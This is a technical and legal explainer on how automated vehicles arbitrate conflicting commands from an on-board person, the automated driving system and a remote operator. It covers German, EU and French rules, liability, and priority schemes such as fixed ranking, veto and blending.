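# Who has control when a vehicle, its driver and a remote operator intervene at once: priority rules and their safety trade-offs

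## The three parties that can control a vehicle, and how their commands conflict

A road vehicle can now take driving commands from three parties. A person on board can use the steering wheel and pedals. The vehicle's automation can steer, brake and choose manoeuvres. A remote operator in a control centre, connected over a mobile network, can advise the automation or drive the vehicle. Usually only one of them is active. When two or three act at once, a priority rule has to determine whose command takes effect. Engineers call this process arbitration, and the rule can be as simple as a fixed ranking.

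Suppose an automated shuttle has stopped behind a parked van because its software cannot find a way past. A remote operator sees an empty road on the cameras and tells the shuttle to go. As it starts to roll, its sensors detect a pedestrian stepping out from behind the van, and it brakes. An employee on board has also seen the pedestrian, and grabs the steering wheel and pulls left. Within a second or so, the shuttle has received commands to proceed, stop and swerve. Each was reasonable given the information behind it, but combined they would leave the shuttle rolling forward, partly braked, on a new heading, which none of the commands called for.

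### Who the parties are

The person on board may be an ordinary driver, a passenger or a safety monitor, who is an employee riding along to stop the vehicle or take over, like the one on the shuttle. *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (Wolf, Krauss and colleagues, 2025) explains that control centres exist largely to make safety monitors unnecessary. An operating company can still keep both the monitors and a control centre for a while.

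Vehicle automation is of two kinds. Driver assistance, such as lane keeping or emergency braking, acts while a human remains the driver. An automated driving system (ADS) performs the whole driving task: steering, controlling speed, detecting and responding to objects, planning manoeuvres and signalling. The distinction comes from SAE J3016, a standard that grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Levels 1 and 2 the system does part of the driving task. From Level 3 upwards it does all of it, though at Levels 3 and 4 only within its operational design domain, the roads and conditions it was designed for. A Level 3 system can rely on a human to take over at its limits. At Levels 4 and 5 the system must be able to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash, without human help.

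This scale does not cover emergency braking. Shi, Wolf and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* that the standard grades only sustained automation, and an emergency brake acts only momentarily. It can therefore intervene against whoever is driving.

A vehicle's automation level can also change during a trip. According to Bogdoll, Orf and colleagues (2021), in *Taxonomy and Survey on Remote Human Input Systems for Driving Automation Systems*, a Level 4 vehicle that gets through a difficulty with remote advice remains at Level 4, but one that needs a remote driver drops to the range of Levels 1 and 2. Once remote driving begins, the position given to "the ADS" in a priority ranking may therefore cover only the emergency brake and any assistance functions still running.

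A remote operator, in the broad sense, is anyone outside the vehicle who can influence how it moves. Wolf and colleagues divide this role between a remote operator, who deals with one vehicle at a time, and a fleet manager, who watches many, sets routes and leaves safety-critical decisions to the remote operator. They add that the fleet manager might also stop a vehicle, since that takes little time, but doubt whether someone watching a whole fleet knows enough about one street to do it well. The remote operator and the fleet manager can therefore give the same vehicle conflicting commands.

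### Assisting, driving and intervening from a distance

Remote assistance is information, advice or approval that a distant person sends to an automated driving system (ADS), which continues to drive. In remote driving, that person steers, brakes or accelerates the vehicle in real time, which Germany has allowed on public roads since December 2025. The two can look identical to the operator, so Shi and colleagues distinguish them by where the remote input enters the vehicle software's chain of sensing, planning and acting. They classify input used for sensing or planning as assistance, and input sent directly to the controllers or actuators as driving.

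In one example, an operator with a steering wheel and pedals "drives" over an object that the vehicle cannot identify. If the software uses this input only to learn that the object is harmless, and then does the driving itself, the operator's input counts as assistance despite the steering wheel. The shuttle's "go" command is ambiguous in the same way. If it is an approval, the ADS remains free to check, replan or refuse, but if it works like pressure on a remote accelerator pedal, it competes with the brake.

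The line between remote assistance and remote driving is less clear in practice than in the definition. *Survey on Teleoperation Concepts for Automated Vehicles* (Majstorović, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) classes waypoint guidance as assistance: the operator clicks points on a map or camera image, and the vehicle plans its own trajectory through them and makes the final decision. It classes trajectory guidance as driving, because the operator supplies the path and speed and the vehicle only tracks them. A working group at BASt, Germany's federal highway research institute, instead counted an operator's trajectory as assistance, provided that a vehicle-based function that prevents accidents carries it out (Baumann, Bengler and colleagues, *Technical report of the working group "Research Needs in Teleoperation"*). That condition matters for priority, so anyone who reads "remote assistance"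 in a specification still has to find out what the vehicle may refuse.

One kind of assistance weakens the refusal. Majstorović and colleagues describe a method in which the operator draws a polygon around a falsely detected object and the vehicle reclassifies the area as free space. Shi and colleagues warn that such input can make the system ignore an object it had already detected, which may compromise its collision avoidance, and they require the operator to monitor the vehicle continuously in that case. If the shuttle's operator had cleared the patch of road beside the van in this way, the pedestrian might have stepped into an area that the software was treating as free space.

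Wolf and colleagues add remote intervention, in which the operator overrides the ADS without driving the vehicle. The operator can release the vehicle to start or continue, bring it to a safe halt, or switch the automation off. Many publications treat remote intervention as part of assistance or driving, so it is easy to overlook, yet a stop button pressed in a control centre is among the most likely ways for a remote command to override an active ADS.

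### Where each command enters the driving task

Baumann and colleagues use Donges's division of driving into navigation, guidance and stabilisation. Navigation is choosing a route. Guidance is setting the path and target speed for the next stretch, for instance following a truck at a fixed gap while staying in lane. Stabilisation is making the continual small steering and pedal corrections that keep the vehicle on that path. Lower levels can also affect higher ones, so a stabilisation problem can force a new path, and a blocked path can force a new route.

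A human driver, on board or remote, does all three, but much of the work happens in the driver's head and only the last part reaches the vehicle as a command. Other commands enter higher up:

| Command | Level of entry | What happens before the wheels respond |
|---|---|---|
| New route from the control centre | Navigation | The ADS works out a path and a speed |
| Permission to proceed, chosen path, waypoints | Guidance | The ADS plans the trajectory and can deviate or refuse |
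| Complete trajectory from a remote operator | Guidance | The vehicle tracks it without replanning |
| Remote steering and pedal commands | Stabilisation | They go to the actuators, unless a controller in the vehicle overrides them |
| Steering wheel and pedals on board | Stabilisation | They act directly, unless the vehicle locks or filters them |
| Emergency braking | Stabilisation | It acts directly on the brakes |

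When two commands at the same level conflict, someone tends to notice, because they feel the wheel resist or see the vehicle slow down while they press the accelerator. Conflicts between commands at different levels can go unnoticed. Suppose the fleet manager reroutes the shuttle so that it must turn right at the next junction, and the ADS begins to move into the right-hand lane. The employee on board knows only the old route, mistakes the drift for a steering fault and holds the wheel straight. The fleet manager sees a new route on the map that appears to have been accepted, while the employee feels a slight pull on the wheel, so neither may ever learn that their commands conflict.

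Automatic conflict detection does not obviously help here. Varga, Ianniello and colleagues (2026), in *From Shared Control to Symbiosis*, propose two measures for simultaneous inputs from a human and an automation. Leaving aside small terms that prevent division by zero, they are:

- **Opposition** = ½(1 − cos θ), where θ is the angle between the two inputs. It is 0 when both push the same way and 1 when they push in opposite directions.
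- **Effort mismatch** = the difference between the strengths of the two inputs, divided by their sum. If one pushes three times as hard as the other, it is 0.5.

An accelerator command against a brake command scores 1 for opposition. Braking against a sideways swerve scores 0.5, because the two accelerations are at right angles. The measures can't score a route, which has no direction or strength in this sense. In the rerouting example, they would detect the conflict between the employee and the ADS but miss the fleet manager's role in causing it. *Shared control is the sharp end of cooperation* gives a reason to expect this gap. It treats shared control as cooperation at the control level, while human–machine cooperation in general can extend to higher levels.

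### Three use cases for remote operation

*Research Needs in Teleoperation* (2025), the report of a BASt working group that met in 2022 and 2023, bases its questions on three use cases. The use cases differ in who drives, and therefore in who makes the final decision when a stopped vehicle is about to move again.

*Assistance on demand (use case A).* A Level 4 or 5 ADS drives and requests help only in exceptional situations. The remote assistant can approve a manoeuvre that the ADS proposes or suggest another, which the ADS must validate. Either the remote assistant or the ADS can put the vehicle into the minimal risk condition, but the ADS makes the final decision to leave it.

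In continuous remote driving (use case B), a remote driver controls the vehicle from the start of the trip until it is parked. The report assumes no Level 4 or 5 ADS on board, so there is no automated planner whose commands could conflict with the remote driver's decision to move off. The vehicle must, however, have an emergency braking function, so the remote driver never has sole control. Baumann and colleagues leave open whether braking alone is enough to reach a minimal risk condition when the connection fails, especially on a motorway.

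In use case C, an event triggers remote driving. The automated driving system drives until it meets a situation it cannot handle, and the vehicle then enters the minimal risk condition. A remote driver takes it through the difficult section and then hands control back. The remote driver makes the final decision to leave the minimal risk condition.

The pedestrian in the shuttle example is protected differently under use cases A and C. Under A, the remote operator's "go" is only a suggestion, so the ADS is allowed to brake. Under C, the ADS is off while the remote driver drives, so any automatic braking has to come from the remaining assistance functions. The use cases give no authority to the employee with a hand on the wheel.

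### Handover and simultaneous intervention

A handover moves control from one party to the next in a planned order. Baumann and colleagues outline a handover in which a Level 3 ADS detects that it will soon leave its operational design domain and sends a remote driver a takeover request with at least ten seconds' notice. They base this figure on UN Regulation 157. The remote driver takes control by deactivating the ADS and can later pass the driving task to the person in the vehicle, again with at least ten seconds' notice.

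Most published procedures are more cautious and stop the vehicle first. In the sequence that *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) derives from expert interviews, the vehicle alerts the operator while carrying out a minimal risk manoeuvre. The operator connects, assesses the scene and takes over once the vehicle has reached a safe state, probably a standstill. The paper describes seamless switching while the vehicle is moving as still unexplored. In the state diagram by Wolf and colleagues, the operator can likewise enter an alternative manoeuvre only from the minimal risk condition. In *Human-Aided Trajectory Planning for Automated Vehicles through Teleoperation and Arbitration Graphs* (2025), the planner keeps issuing a "stay where you are" trajectory until the operator has approved a new one. *Guiding, not Driving* (2025) calls the transfer of control in remote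 driving well defined, which is a fair description of these procedures.

An orderly handover is well defined because a stationary vehicle can wait. Simultaneous intervention allows no such pause, because a second party acts while the first is still in command and nobody has agreed to give up control. This can happen even within the orderly procedures. After handing back control, the operator typically watches the ADS drive and may step in if something goes wrong, while the ADS is still driving the moving vehicle. Wolf and colleagues also assume that the minimal risk manoeuvre always succeeds, and note that otherwise an emergency stop would have to override the ADS. Their diagram does not include that stop, which is the kind of event priority rules are meant to handle.

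### Sorting the conflicts

Conflicts are simplest to sort by pair: person on board against automation, remote operator against automation, and remote operator against person on board. The shuttle has all three pairs at once, and a separate rule for each may not resolve a conflict among all three parties. Suppose the employee's steering overrides the ADS, the ADS can reject the remote operator's commands, and the remote operator can lock the controls on board. Each rule is defensible alone, but together they are circular, so no party has final priority when all three act.

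The conflict also depends on which control is in dispute. If one party steers left to avoid an obstacle and the other steers right, averaging their commands can send the vehicle straight into it. Braking and accelerating are opposites on a single scale, while two parties who both brake disagree only about how hard. Permission to proceed is either given or not. An accelerator command ends when the pedal is released, but permission can remain in effect after the situation has changed, as the shuttle's did when the pedestrian appeared.

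Then there is the cause. *A hierarchical framework to analyze shared control conflicts between human and machine* identifies five possible sources: intent, information gathering, information processing, decision-making and action implementation. For a vehicle with a remote operator a slightly different list is handier, because delay deserves a line of its own:

| Cause | How it could arise at the parked van | Nearest source in the framework |
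|---|---|---|
| Different information | The van hides the pedestrian from the operator's camera | Information gathering |
| Different goals | The operator wants to clear the lane, the employee to protect the passengers | Intent |
| Delay | The road was empty when the operator's picture left the vehicle | None of its own |
| Error | The software takes a shadow for a pedestrian, or the operator misjudges a gap | Information processing or decision-making |
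| Unintended input | The employee grabs the wheel to keep from falling | Action implementation |

Unlike other conflicts, conflicts over goals do not fade by themselves. Varga and colleagues simulated a moving point under two equally weighted controllers, one representing a human and the other an automation, with targets 0.6 units apart. When neither gave way, both kept pushing. The paper's control gains imply that the point came to rest about 0.25 units from the human's target, where neither controller was aiming. When the automation moved its target to the human's, the conflict disappeared. However, the simulation involved no actual person, and the automation had exact information about the human's goal, which a vehicle usually will not have.

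Conflicts that arise from a difference in information need a different remedy, because the party with the better view should prevail. According to the framework, conflict is undesirable when the human is right, because it causes nuisance and worsens performance, and desirable when the machine is right, because it can warn the human or overrule a mistake. This is true but hard to apply, because the system may not be able to tell who is right. A driver who pulls the wheel left to save a pedestrian can produce the same signal as one who pulls it left for balance, and when the brakes come on, the sensor data may not show whether the thing beside the van is a pedestrian or a shadow.

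## What the law already decides about who may overrule whom

An arbitration system often cannot tell which party is right, but in some conflicts it does not need to, because the law already specifies whose command counts. Designers need to know these rules before choosing anything else. They equally need to know where the law has gaps, which tend to occur when two parties act in the same second.

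Germany has separate rules for three arrangements: a driver using automation, a driverless vehicle with a remote supervisor, and a vehicle driven remotely. The EU and French rules on remote intervention mostly cover driverless vehicles. Britain and California also have their own rules, Britain's being in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, so a priority order that satisfies a German authority may not satisfy a British or Californian one.

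### The driver's right to override

The oldest relevant law is the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a 1968 treaty that gives its member states common traffic rules. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Autonomous vehicles* explains that the convention is public international law and influences the German legislator only indirectly. An engineer therefore cannot use it to determine which of two commands a particular steering system should follow. Herde (2025), in slides for the testing company TÜV SÜD, lists the convention as a legal hurdle to automated driving in Germany until 2016, and links the change to automated functions in which the driver can intervene directly. According to Herde, Germany added the new provision to its Road Traffic Act in 2017.

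Germany's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz (StVG)* (1909), in the edition of the Bundesministerium der Justiz, gives the driver priority over an automated driving function. Under section 1a, the driver must be able to override the function manually or deactivate it at any time, whether or not the driver is right to do so. Section 1b lets the driver turn away from the traffic while the function drives, but the driver must stay alert enough to take over without delay when the system requests it or when the conditions for using the function obviously no longer hold.

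Section 1a lets the manufacturer choose whether the driver's intervention overrides the automation or deactivates it. If the driver overrides the automation, it can stay on in the background and resume when the driver lets go. If the driver deactivates it, it stays off until someone switches it on again. The difference matters a great deal to a driver who pulls hard on the wheel once and then assumes that the car is driving itself again. Section 1a also sets no minimum force or duration, so it does not distinguish a deliberate pull from a knee against the wheel. UN technical regulations deal with such thresholds. Because the section covers functions that can perform the driving task, it does not settle whether an emergency brake may act against the driver's pedal input.

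### The technical supervisor and the vehicle's duty to refuse

In 2021 Germany added rules, starting at section 1d, for vehicles that operate without a driver inside an approved area, which the Library of Congress (2021) places at SAE Level 4. The human with authority is the technical supervisor (*Technische Aufsicht*), a natural person who can approve manoeuvres for the vehicle and deactivate it. The BASt working group classes this role as remote assistance. According to the Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport's *German and European Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2024), the supervisor does not replace a driver and need not watch the vehicle constantly, but must be able to respond when it signals that a manoeuvre needs approval or that it needs to be deactivated.

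Suppose the shuttle from the previous section can pass the parked van only by crossing a solid line. Because crossing it would break traffic law, section 1e requires the vehicle to enter the minimal risk condition by itself. The vehicle then proposes a manoeuvre to the supervisor and sends data for assessing it. The supervisor must assess the proposal and release the manoeuvre if the data allow a judgement and the manoeuvre does not endanger road safety. The vehicle then carries it out. The government's original bill, in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), had a weaker human check because it required the supervisor to release the manoeuvre as soon as the vehicle displayed it and the data allowed an assessment, without expressly requiring the manoeuvre to be safe.

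Sometimes the vehicle has no workable proposal, and the supervisor specifies a manoeuvre instead. The Road Traffic Act then requires the vehicle to check the manoeuvre and, if it would endanger people in traffic or bystanders, to refuse it and go to the minimal risk condition. Because refusal is mandatory, a manufacturer cannot offer the supervisor a second button that forces the manoeuvre through. Section 1e relaxes some requirements for vehicles that depend on specified manoeuvres, but only those in numbers 1 to 4 of its second paragraph, and the duty to refuse is in number 5.

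The veto applies only when a manoeuvre would endanger people, so one that would merely scrape the van does not trigger it, although the Act separately requires an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce damage of any kind, with priority for human life. As worded, the veto also covers only manoeuvres that the supervisor specifies. If the shuttle proposed the manoeuvre, the supervisor released it and the pedestrian then stepped out, the vehicle would presumably brake under the accident-avoidance requirement instead. The pedestrian is protected either way, but the veto clause sends the vehicle into the minimal risk condition, whereas after ordinary braking the shuttle could wait for the pedestrian to cross and carry on.

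Section 1e also does not specify how certain the vehicle must be before it refuses a manoeuvre. If its software mistakes a shadow for a pedestrian, the vehicle will refuse, and the section gives the supervisor no power to insist, even when the camera shows an empty road. The supervisor can try a different manoeuvre or send someone to drive. The legislator has accepted that a veto nobody can overrule will sometimes leave a vehicle standing unnecessarily.

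An operator may be able to get around the vehicle's veto by marking the area around a detected object as free space, since the vehicle's check might then find no danger there. Section 1e has no rule about this. To protect the veto, designers should probably block such edits around anything that might be a person.

The vehicle cannot, however, override a command to stop. The supervisor and the occupants can each deactivate the driving function at any time. The vehicle must then put itself into the minimal risk condition, which the Act defines as a standstill at the safest possible place with the hazard lights on, so the vehicle still determines where it stops. The 2021 bill gave the power to deactivate only to the supervisor, and its definition of the minimal risk condition mentioned the safety of other road users and third parties but not of the occupants. The Act now includes the occupants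 in both provisions.

The Act entitles occupants to stop a driverless vehicle but gives them no right to steer it. Whether the employee who grabs the shuttle's wheel has deactivated the vehicle depends on how the manufacturer has built it. Once the vehicle is in the minimal risk condition, the supervisor must contact the occupants immediately and take the measures that safety requires, but sections 1d to 1g do not make a restart depend on the occupants' consent. A supervisor who thinks that a passenger pressed the button by mistake could restart the vehicle, and the passenger could stop it again. No provision in those sections prevents this from repeating.

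The vehicle must also go to the minimal risk condition if the radio link to its supervisor breaks or someone gains unauthorised access to that link. The BASt group observes that losing the link has little or no impact on automated driving, so a vehicle stopped under this rule might well have been able to continue.

The supervisor has to be a natural person, so the Act gives no powers to a control centre as such. A fleet manager who is not the technical supervisor has no authority under these sections to release a manoeuvre, which settles one of the conflicts inside the control centre. Bitkom's *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), a position paper from the German digital industry association, argues for letting a company hold the role, with clearly assigned tasks for its staff. That would make large fleets easier to run, but it would also let the company decide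 which colleague prevails, unless the law also specified who does what.

### When the remote operator is the driver

Remote driving falls under a different German text, the *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (StVFernLV, 2025), published in the Bundesgesetzblatt. It took effect on 1 December 2025 and expires at the end of November 2030. Until the end of 2026, operators can also get permission through an older system of exemptions.

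The ordinance allows two arrangements between the remote driver and a person on board, and the operating company must choose one in advance. If the company's plan provides for a person on board who can take over, that person's use of the steering wheel or pedals must switch off the remote driving equipment. If the vehicle carries people but the plan provides for no such person, the vehicle must block any intervention through the wheel and pedals. Priority therefore depends on a role fixed before the trip, so the first person to see a danger may have no working controls.

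The first arrangement favours the person on board more completely than some designers would like. Once remote driving is off, the remote equipment may have no influence on the vehicle. If a remote driver is braking hard for the pedestrian and the employee pulls the wheel to the left, the pull ends remote driving, including the remote driver's braking. Only the employee's steering and any braking by the emergency brake remain. The ordinance has no provision for combining one party's steering with the other's braking.

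It also sets no minimum force for this takeover. Occupants must have an emergency stop switch that is protected against unintended use, but the wheel and pedals don't need this protection. So an employee who grabs the wheel to keep from falling could become the driver.

Under the second arrangement, passengers have only the stop switch, which ends remote driving and makes the vehicle bring itself into the minimal risk condition. The remote driver has a stop switch with the same effect. A fleet may well move from one arrangement to the other, because an authority can make its permission conditional on having a safety driver on board for a certain period. When that period ends, the steering wheel may go from overriding everyone to doing nothing, so staff who have worked under both arrangements will need to know which one applies to the vehicle they are in.

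Automation has less say against a remote driver than against a technical supervisor, since the ordinance does not require a planner that checks each manoeuvre. The vehicle must have an emergency braking system, and on motorways a lane-keeping system as well. For the way the brake works, the ordinance refers to the type-approval rules, and it does not itself settle whether the remote driver may press through an automatic braking. In a few cases the vehicle takes over entirely and has to reach the minimal risk condition without help:

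- when it loses a data link that remote driving needs,
- when a system needed for driving fails,
- when the remote driver is absent, or fails to react to warnings about inattention.

A slow link gets different treatment from a lost one. The relevant latency is the sum of two delays, from the vehicle's camera to the operator's screen and from the operator's controls to the vehicle's actuators. If the sum exceeds 0.2 seconds, the system must calculate and display a lower speed, at which the vehicle covers no more ground during the longer delay than it would have covered in 0.2 seconds at its present speed:

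adjusted speed = present speed × 0.2 ÷ measured latency in seconds

At 50 km/h and a latency of 0.25 seconds, the result is 40 km/h. The remote driver has the duty to slow down. The ordinance does not require the vehicle to enforce the lower speed, though it does require a fixed limit of 80 km/h.

After a stop, it is again easier for a person on board to take control than for a remote operator. A person in the vehicle can end the minimal risk condition by taking over the driving, but remote driving may resume only once someone has identified and removed whatever triggered the condition. If a frightened passenger triggered it by using the stop switch, it is unclear what removing the trigger would involve.

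The ordinance does not change sections 1a to 1k of the Road Traffic Act. One person at one desk could therefore be a technical supervisor one minute and a remote driver the next, when the vehicle's veto no longer applies. The display at that desk has to make it unmistakable which role the person is in.

### Remote intervention in EU and French rules

Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 governs the type-approval of fully automated vehicles, which is the approval a design needs before vehicles go on the road. DGITM's *Automated road transport systems* (2024), a methodological document from the French transport ministry, summarises the regulation as it stood in January 2024, so designers need to check the details against the current text. A "remote intervention operator" may carry out the tasks of an on-board operator from a distance if this is safe, but must not drive, because the automated driving system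 (ADS) continues to perform the whole driving task. Someone outside the vehicle may drive it only by remote control at low speed, from at most 10 metres away and with the vehicle in direct sight, for maintenance or after a minimal risk manoeuvre.

The testing requirements complicate this apparently clear ranking, because they include scenarios in which the remote intervention operator overrides the ADS. The ranking and the requirements are consistent only if an override can be something less than driving, such as an instruction to break off a manoeuvre.

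The rule for leaving the minimal risk condition has a gap that is harder to resolve. To confirm that the cause of the stop is gone, DGITM lists the ADS's self-checks, the on-board operator and the remote operator, linked by "or/and". If the self-check still reports a fault but the remote operator confirms that the cause is gone, that wording could be read as letting the vehicle move or as keeping it stopped. A cautious manufacturer would require every available party to agree before the vehicle moves, and accept more delays.

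In Germany, a driverless vehicle with EU approval still seems to need the ability to refuse its supervisor's instructions. The Bundesministerium der Justiz copy of the Road Traffic Act from November 2023 required a driverless vehicle to have a German operating permit. The version amended in May 2026 accepts an EU type-approval instead, but it lists the technical requirements of section 1e, which include this ability, as a separate condition of operation.

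France also doesn't let the remote operator drive, but it allows the operator's action to prevail. Decree 2021-873 defines remote intervention as activating or deactivating the system, instructing it to perform, change or interrupt a manoeuvre, acknowledging a manoeuvre the system proposes, or changing the route or stops. Only an authorised person with a licence for that category of vehicle may intervene.

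DGITM's non-binding reading distinguishes an instruction from a pure command. The system must carry out an instruction while ensuring people's safety, and it remains responsible for the manoeuvre. A remote action can therefore prevail over one from the ADS without making the remote operator the driver.

At the parked van, a French ADS that receives "go" should go if it can do so safely. The outcome is probably the same as in Germany, but the German Act prescribes both the refusal of an unsafe instruction and the stop that follows, while DGITM's reading leaves more of that to the system's design. DGITM applies the same principle to interrupting a manoeuvre, so an ADS halfway across the opposite lane might finish passing the van before it obeyed an instruction to break off, because stopping there would be worse. The German vehicle has similar freedom after a deactivation because it chooses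 the safest place to stop.

### Liability after an override

Under German law, the first thing to establish after an accident is each person's role, because the last command alone does not show who the driver was. Section 1a treats the person who activates an automated function and uses it to control the vehicle as the driver, even while the function steers. In a vehicle with a driver, grabbing the wheel therefore does not change who the driver is. The driver's conduct is then judged by whether they stayed alert enough before the intervention and how they steered after it.

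A driverless vehicle has no such person, so the Road Traffic Act divides the duties. The supervisor must assess manoeuvres before releasing them. The keeper, roughly the person or company that runs the vehicle, must make sure someone performs the supervisor's tasks. The manufacturer must make a binding declaration that the vehicle meets the requirements of section 1e, including the veto.

If the vehicle refuses a dangerous manoeuvre, the supervisor's misjudgement causes little more than a delay. If it carries out the manoeuvre and injures someone, the supervisor has judged wrongly and the vehicle has failed to refuse. Sections 1d to 1g do not divide the blame between them. The Library of Congress notes that the keeper must take out additional liability insurance for the supervisor, so the injured person should at least have an insurer to claim from.

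A remote driver counts as the driver for as long as they control the vehicle or are obliged to. A remote driver who walks away from the controls is still obliged to drive and so remains the driver. The same presumably applies when the vehicle brakes automatically. When a person on board takes the wheel and thereby switches off the remote equipment, the role presumably passes to that person, although the StVFernLV contains no explicit rule on this. The vehicle's liability insurance must also cover the remote driver. Both German texts also require the keeper to store data that injured parties can request for their claims.

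DGITM reads the French rules as leaving the system responsible for carrying out a manoeuvre even when a remote instruction has prevailed. That points to whoever built or runs the system, rather than the remote operator, as the liable party, but it only describes who performs the driving task and doesn't settle who owes damages. The same is true of the EU definition, under which the ADS keeps driving throughout. An operator who gives a careless instruction could still be at fault under other law.

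A blank cell in the table means that the provisions named in that row have no rule for that pair, though other laws in the same jurisdiction may have one.

| Provisions | Person on board and automation | Remote operator and automation | Remote operator and person on board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, Road Traffic Act, sections 1a and 1b | The driver can override or deactivate at any time | | |
| Germany, Road Traffic Act, sections 1d to 1g | Occupants can deactivate; the vehicle then brings itself to a safe stop | The supervisor can release or specify manoeuvres and deactivate; the vehicle must refuse a specified manoeuvre that endangers people | Either can stop the vehicle; no ranking for a restart |
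| Germany, StVFernLV | A person on board can end the minimal risk condition by taking over | Emergency braking is compulsory; the vehicle stops itself if the link fails or the remote driver is absent or unresponsive | On-board controls switch off remote driving if the plan provides for a takeover; otherwise the vehicle blocks them and occupants have a stop switch |
| EU, Regulation 2022/1426, remote intervention rules as of January 2024 | Self-checks or an on-board operator can confirm that the vehicle may leave the minimal risk condition | The operator must not drive; the operator or self-checks can confirm that the vehicle may leave the minimal risk condition | Occupants can call the operator |
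| France, definition of remote intervention in Decree 2021-873 | | The operator can activate, deactivate and instruct; on DGITM's reading the ADS keeps driving | |

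## Choosing the form of the rule: ranking, exclusive control, veto, blending or assessment

The law fixes some outcomes, such as a driver's right to override an automated function, and leaves many others to the manufacturer. For those, a designer must first choose a form of rule for the arbiter, the software that resolves conflicting commands. Most designs use one or more of five forms.

| Form | Input | Decision rule | Output | Typical failure |
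|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ranking | Who is giving a command now | Take the highest-ranked active party | That party's command, unchanged | The top party is wrong and nothing corrects it |
| Exclusive control | Who holds control | Accept only the holder until a handover | The holder's command | The party who sees the danger has no working controls |
| Veto | A command and a safety check | Pass it or refuse it | The command, or a fallback such as stopping | The vehicle stands still for no good reason |
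| Shared control | Two commands and a weight | Take the weighted average | A command that neither party gave | Two safe commands produce an unsafe one |
| Case-by-case arbitration | The commands and an estimate of the situation | Take the command with the lowest expected cost | One party's command | The estimate is wrong, or the choice keeps changing |

### Fixed ranking

The arbiter checks which parties are giving a command, goes down a list and stops at the first active party. Number the parties by rank, with 1 at the top, and the output is:

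u = uₖ, where k is the lowest number among the active parties

Applying this rule requires no information about the road, so it is easy to test, and an investigator can later work out what it must have done. The difficulty is deciding what counts as "active". If the threshold is low, a knee against the steering wheel counts as a command, but if it is high, a real attempt to avoid a pedestrian may not.

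A designer also has to decide whether one ranking covers the whole vehicle or each control has its own. Suppose the shuttle's ranking is employee first, ADS second and remote operator third. While the ADS is braking, the employee pulls the wheel to the left and doesn't touch the pedals. If one ranking covers the whole vehicle, the pull also cancels the braking, which is the same drawback as in the German takeover rule for remote driving. With separate rankings for steering and braking, the employee steers while the ADS brakes, which is usually better.

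Even a well-designed ranking fails when the top-ranked party is wrong. Trautman (2016), in *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control*, describes a driver who has been reading or texting, looks up, wrongly concludes that the car is about to crash, and jerks the wheel. If the driver ranks first, the car leaves a safe path. The ranking gives this driver the same priority as one who jerks the wheel after seeing a child run into the road.

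### Exclusive control

Under exclusive control, the arbiter accepts driving commands from one party and discards everyone else's. Control moves only through a handover. As long as this lockout works, two parties cannot steer against each other, and it is clear afterwards who was driving.

The weak points are the transfers of control. *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* leaves open whether an operator who is already connected should have to request control, or whether the vehicle should enter teleoperation mode by itself and wait for commands. Requiring a request might leave the vehicle waiting for one that nobody sends, while an automatic switch may give control to someone who is still working out what the cameras show. The paper lists three ways back to automated driving: the operator requests it, the vehicle offers it, or the transfer happens automatically, which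 the paper describes as especially suited to remote assistance. An automatic return saves time but could surprise an operator who was about to give another instruction.

Aviation has long experience with exclusive control, since either the pilot or the autopilot flies the aircraft. Its known problem is mode confusion, in which the autopilot does something the pilot does not understand. Trautman asks whether unnecessary disagreement between the two may be part of the cause, but does not test this. The equivalent on the shuttle would be an employee who believes that the ADS is driving when a remote driver is.

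A vehicle that gives one party exclusive control also needs at least one exception to the lockout, usually a stop button that works for everyone, so that whoever sees a danger first can act.

### Veto, and the most cautious command

A party with a veto checks another party's command and either lets it through or refuses it. Refusal alone does not determine what the vehicle does next, so every veto needs a fallback. German law requires a driverless vehicle that refuses its supervisor's dangerous manoeuvre to enter the minimal risk condition. Other designs try the next-best command first.

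For braking, the veto has a very simple numerical form. Each party requests an acceleration, with braking as a negative number, and the arbiter takes the lowest:

a = min(a₁, a₂, …, aₙ)

Suppose the shuttle's remote operator requests +2 m/s², the employee brakes gently at −3 m/s² and the ADS brakes hard at −8 m/s². The vehicle brakes at −8 m/s². Any of the three can slow the vehicle and the others can't prevent it, so the rule doesn't need to rank them.

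It assumes, however, that slower is always safer, which is false on a level crossing. If the shuttle is halfway over the tracks when its software mistakes a shadow for a pedestrian, the operator's +2 is the right command, and the software's −8 leaves the vehicle in the path of a train. The vehicle can avoid much of this problem by entering a crossing only when there is room to leave it, as human drivers learn to do, but the exit can still become blocked after the vehicle has entered.

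A close follower is the more common case. Suppose the shuttle and a car 10 metres behind it are both travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), and the car's driver reacts after one second and then brakes at 8 m/s². If the shuttle also brakes at 8 m/s², the car needs 13.9 metres more than the shuttle to stop and runs into it. If the shuttle brakes at 3 m/s², the gap shrinks by at most 2.4 metres. When the shuttle is reacting to a shadow, hard braking therefore causes a crash and prevents no harm. It may still be right for a real pedestrian, because seat belts and bodywork protect people in cars.

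False alarms also add up. If each of three parties brakes needlessly once in 1,000 km, on separate occasions, the vehicle brakes needlessly three times in that distance. Adding a cautious party to an already cautious vehicle may therefore make it worse for drivers behind to follow without making it much safer.

A veto over more than braking can leave the vehicle stuck. Trautman gives the example of a car that has to merge into heavy traffic. The automation classifies every gap as unsafe, but the driver has made eye contact with someone who is letting the car in. If a collision guard blocks every human command that the automation classifies as unsafe, the car never merges. Without the guard, the startled driver from the earlier example can cause a crash. Both cases are thought experiments, though the merging case is plausible.

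### Blending two commands

Shared control combines two commands into one, usually with a weighted average:

u = a·u₁ + (1 − a)·u₂

The weight a ranges from 0, where the second party has full control, to 1, where the first party does. *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* (2019) therefore treats switching between a human and automation as a special case of blending.

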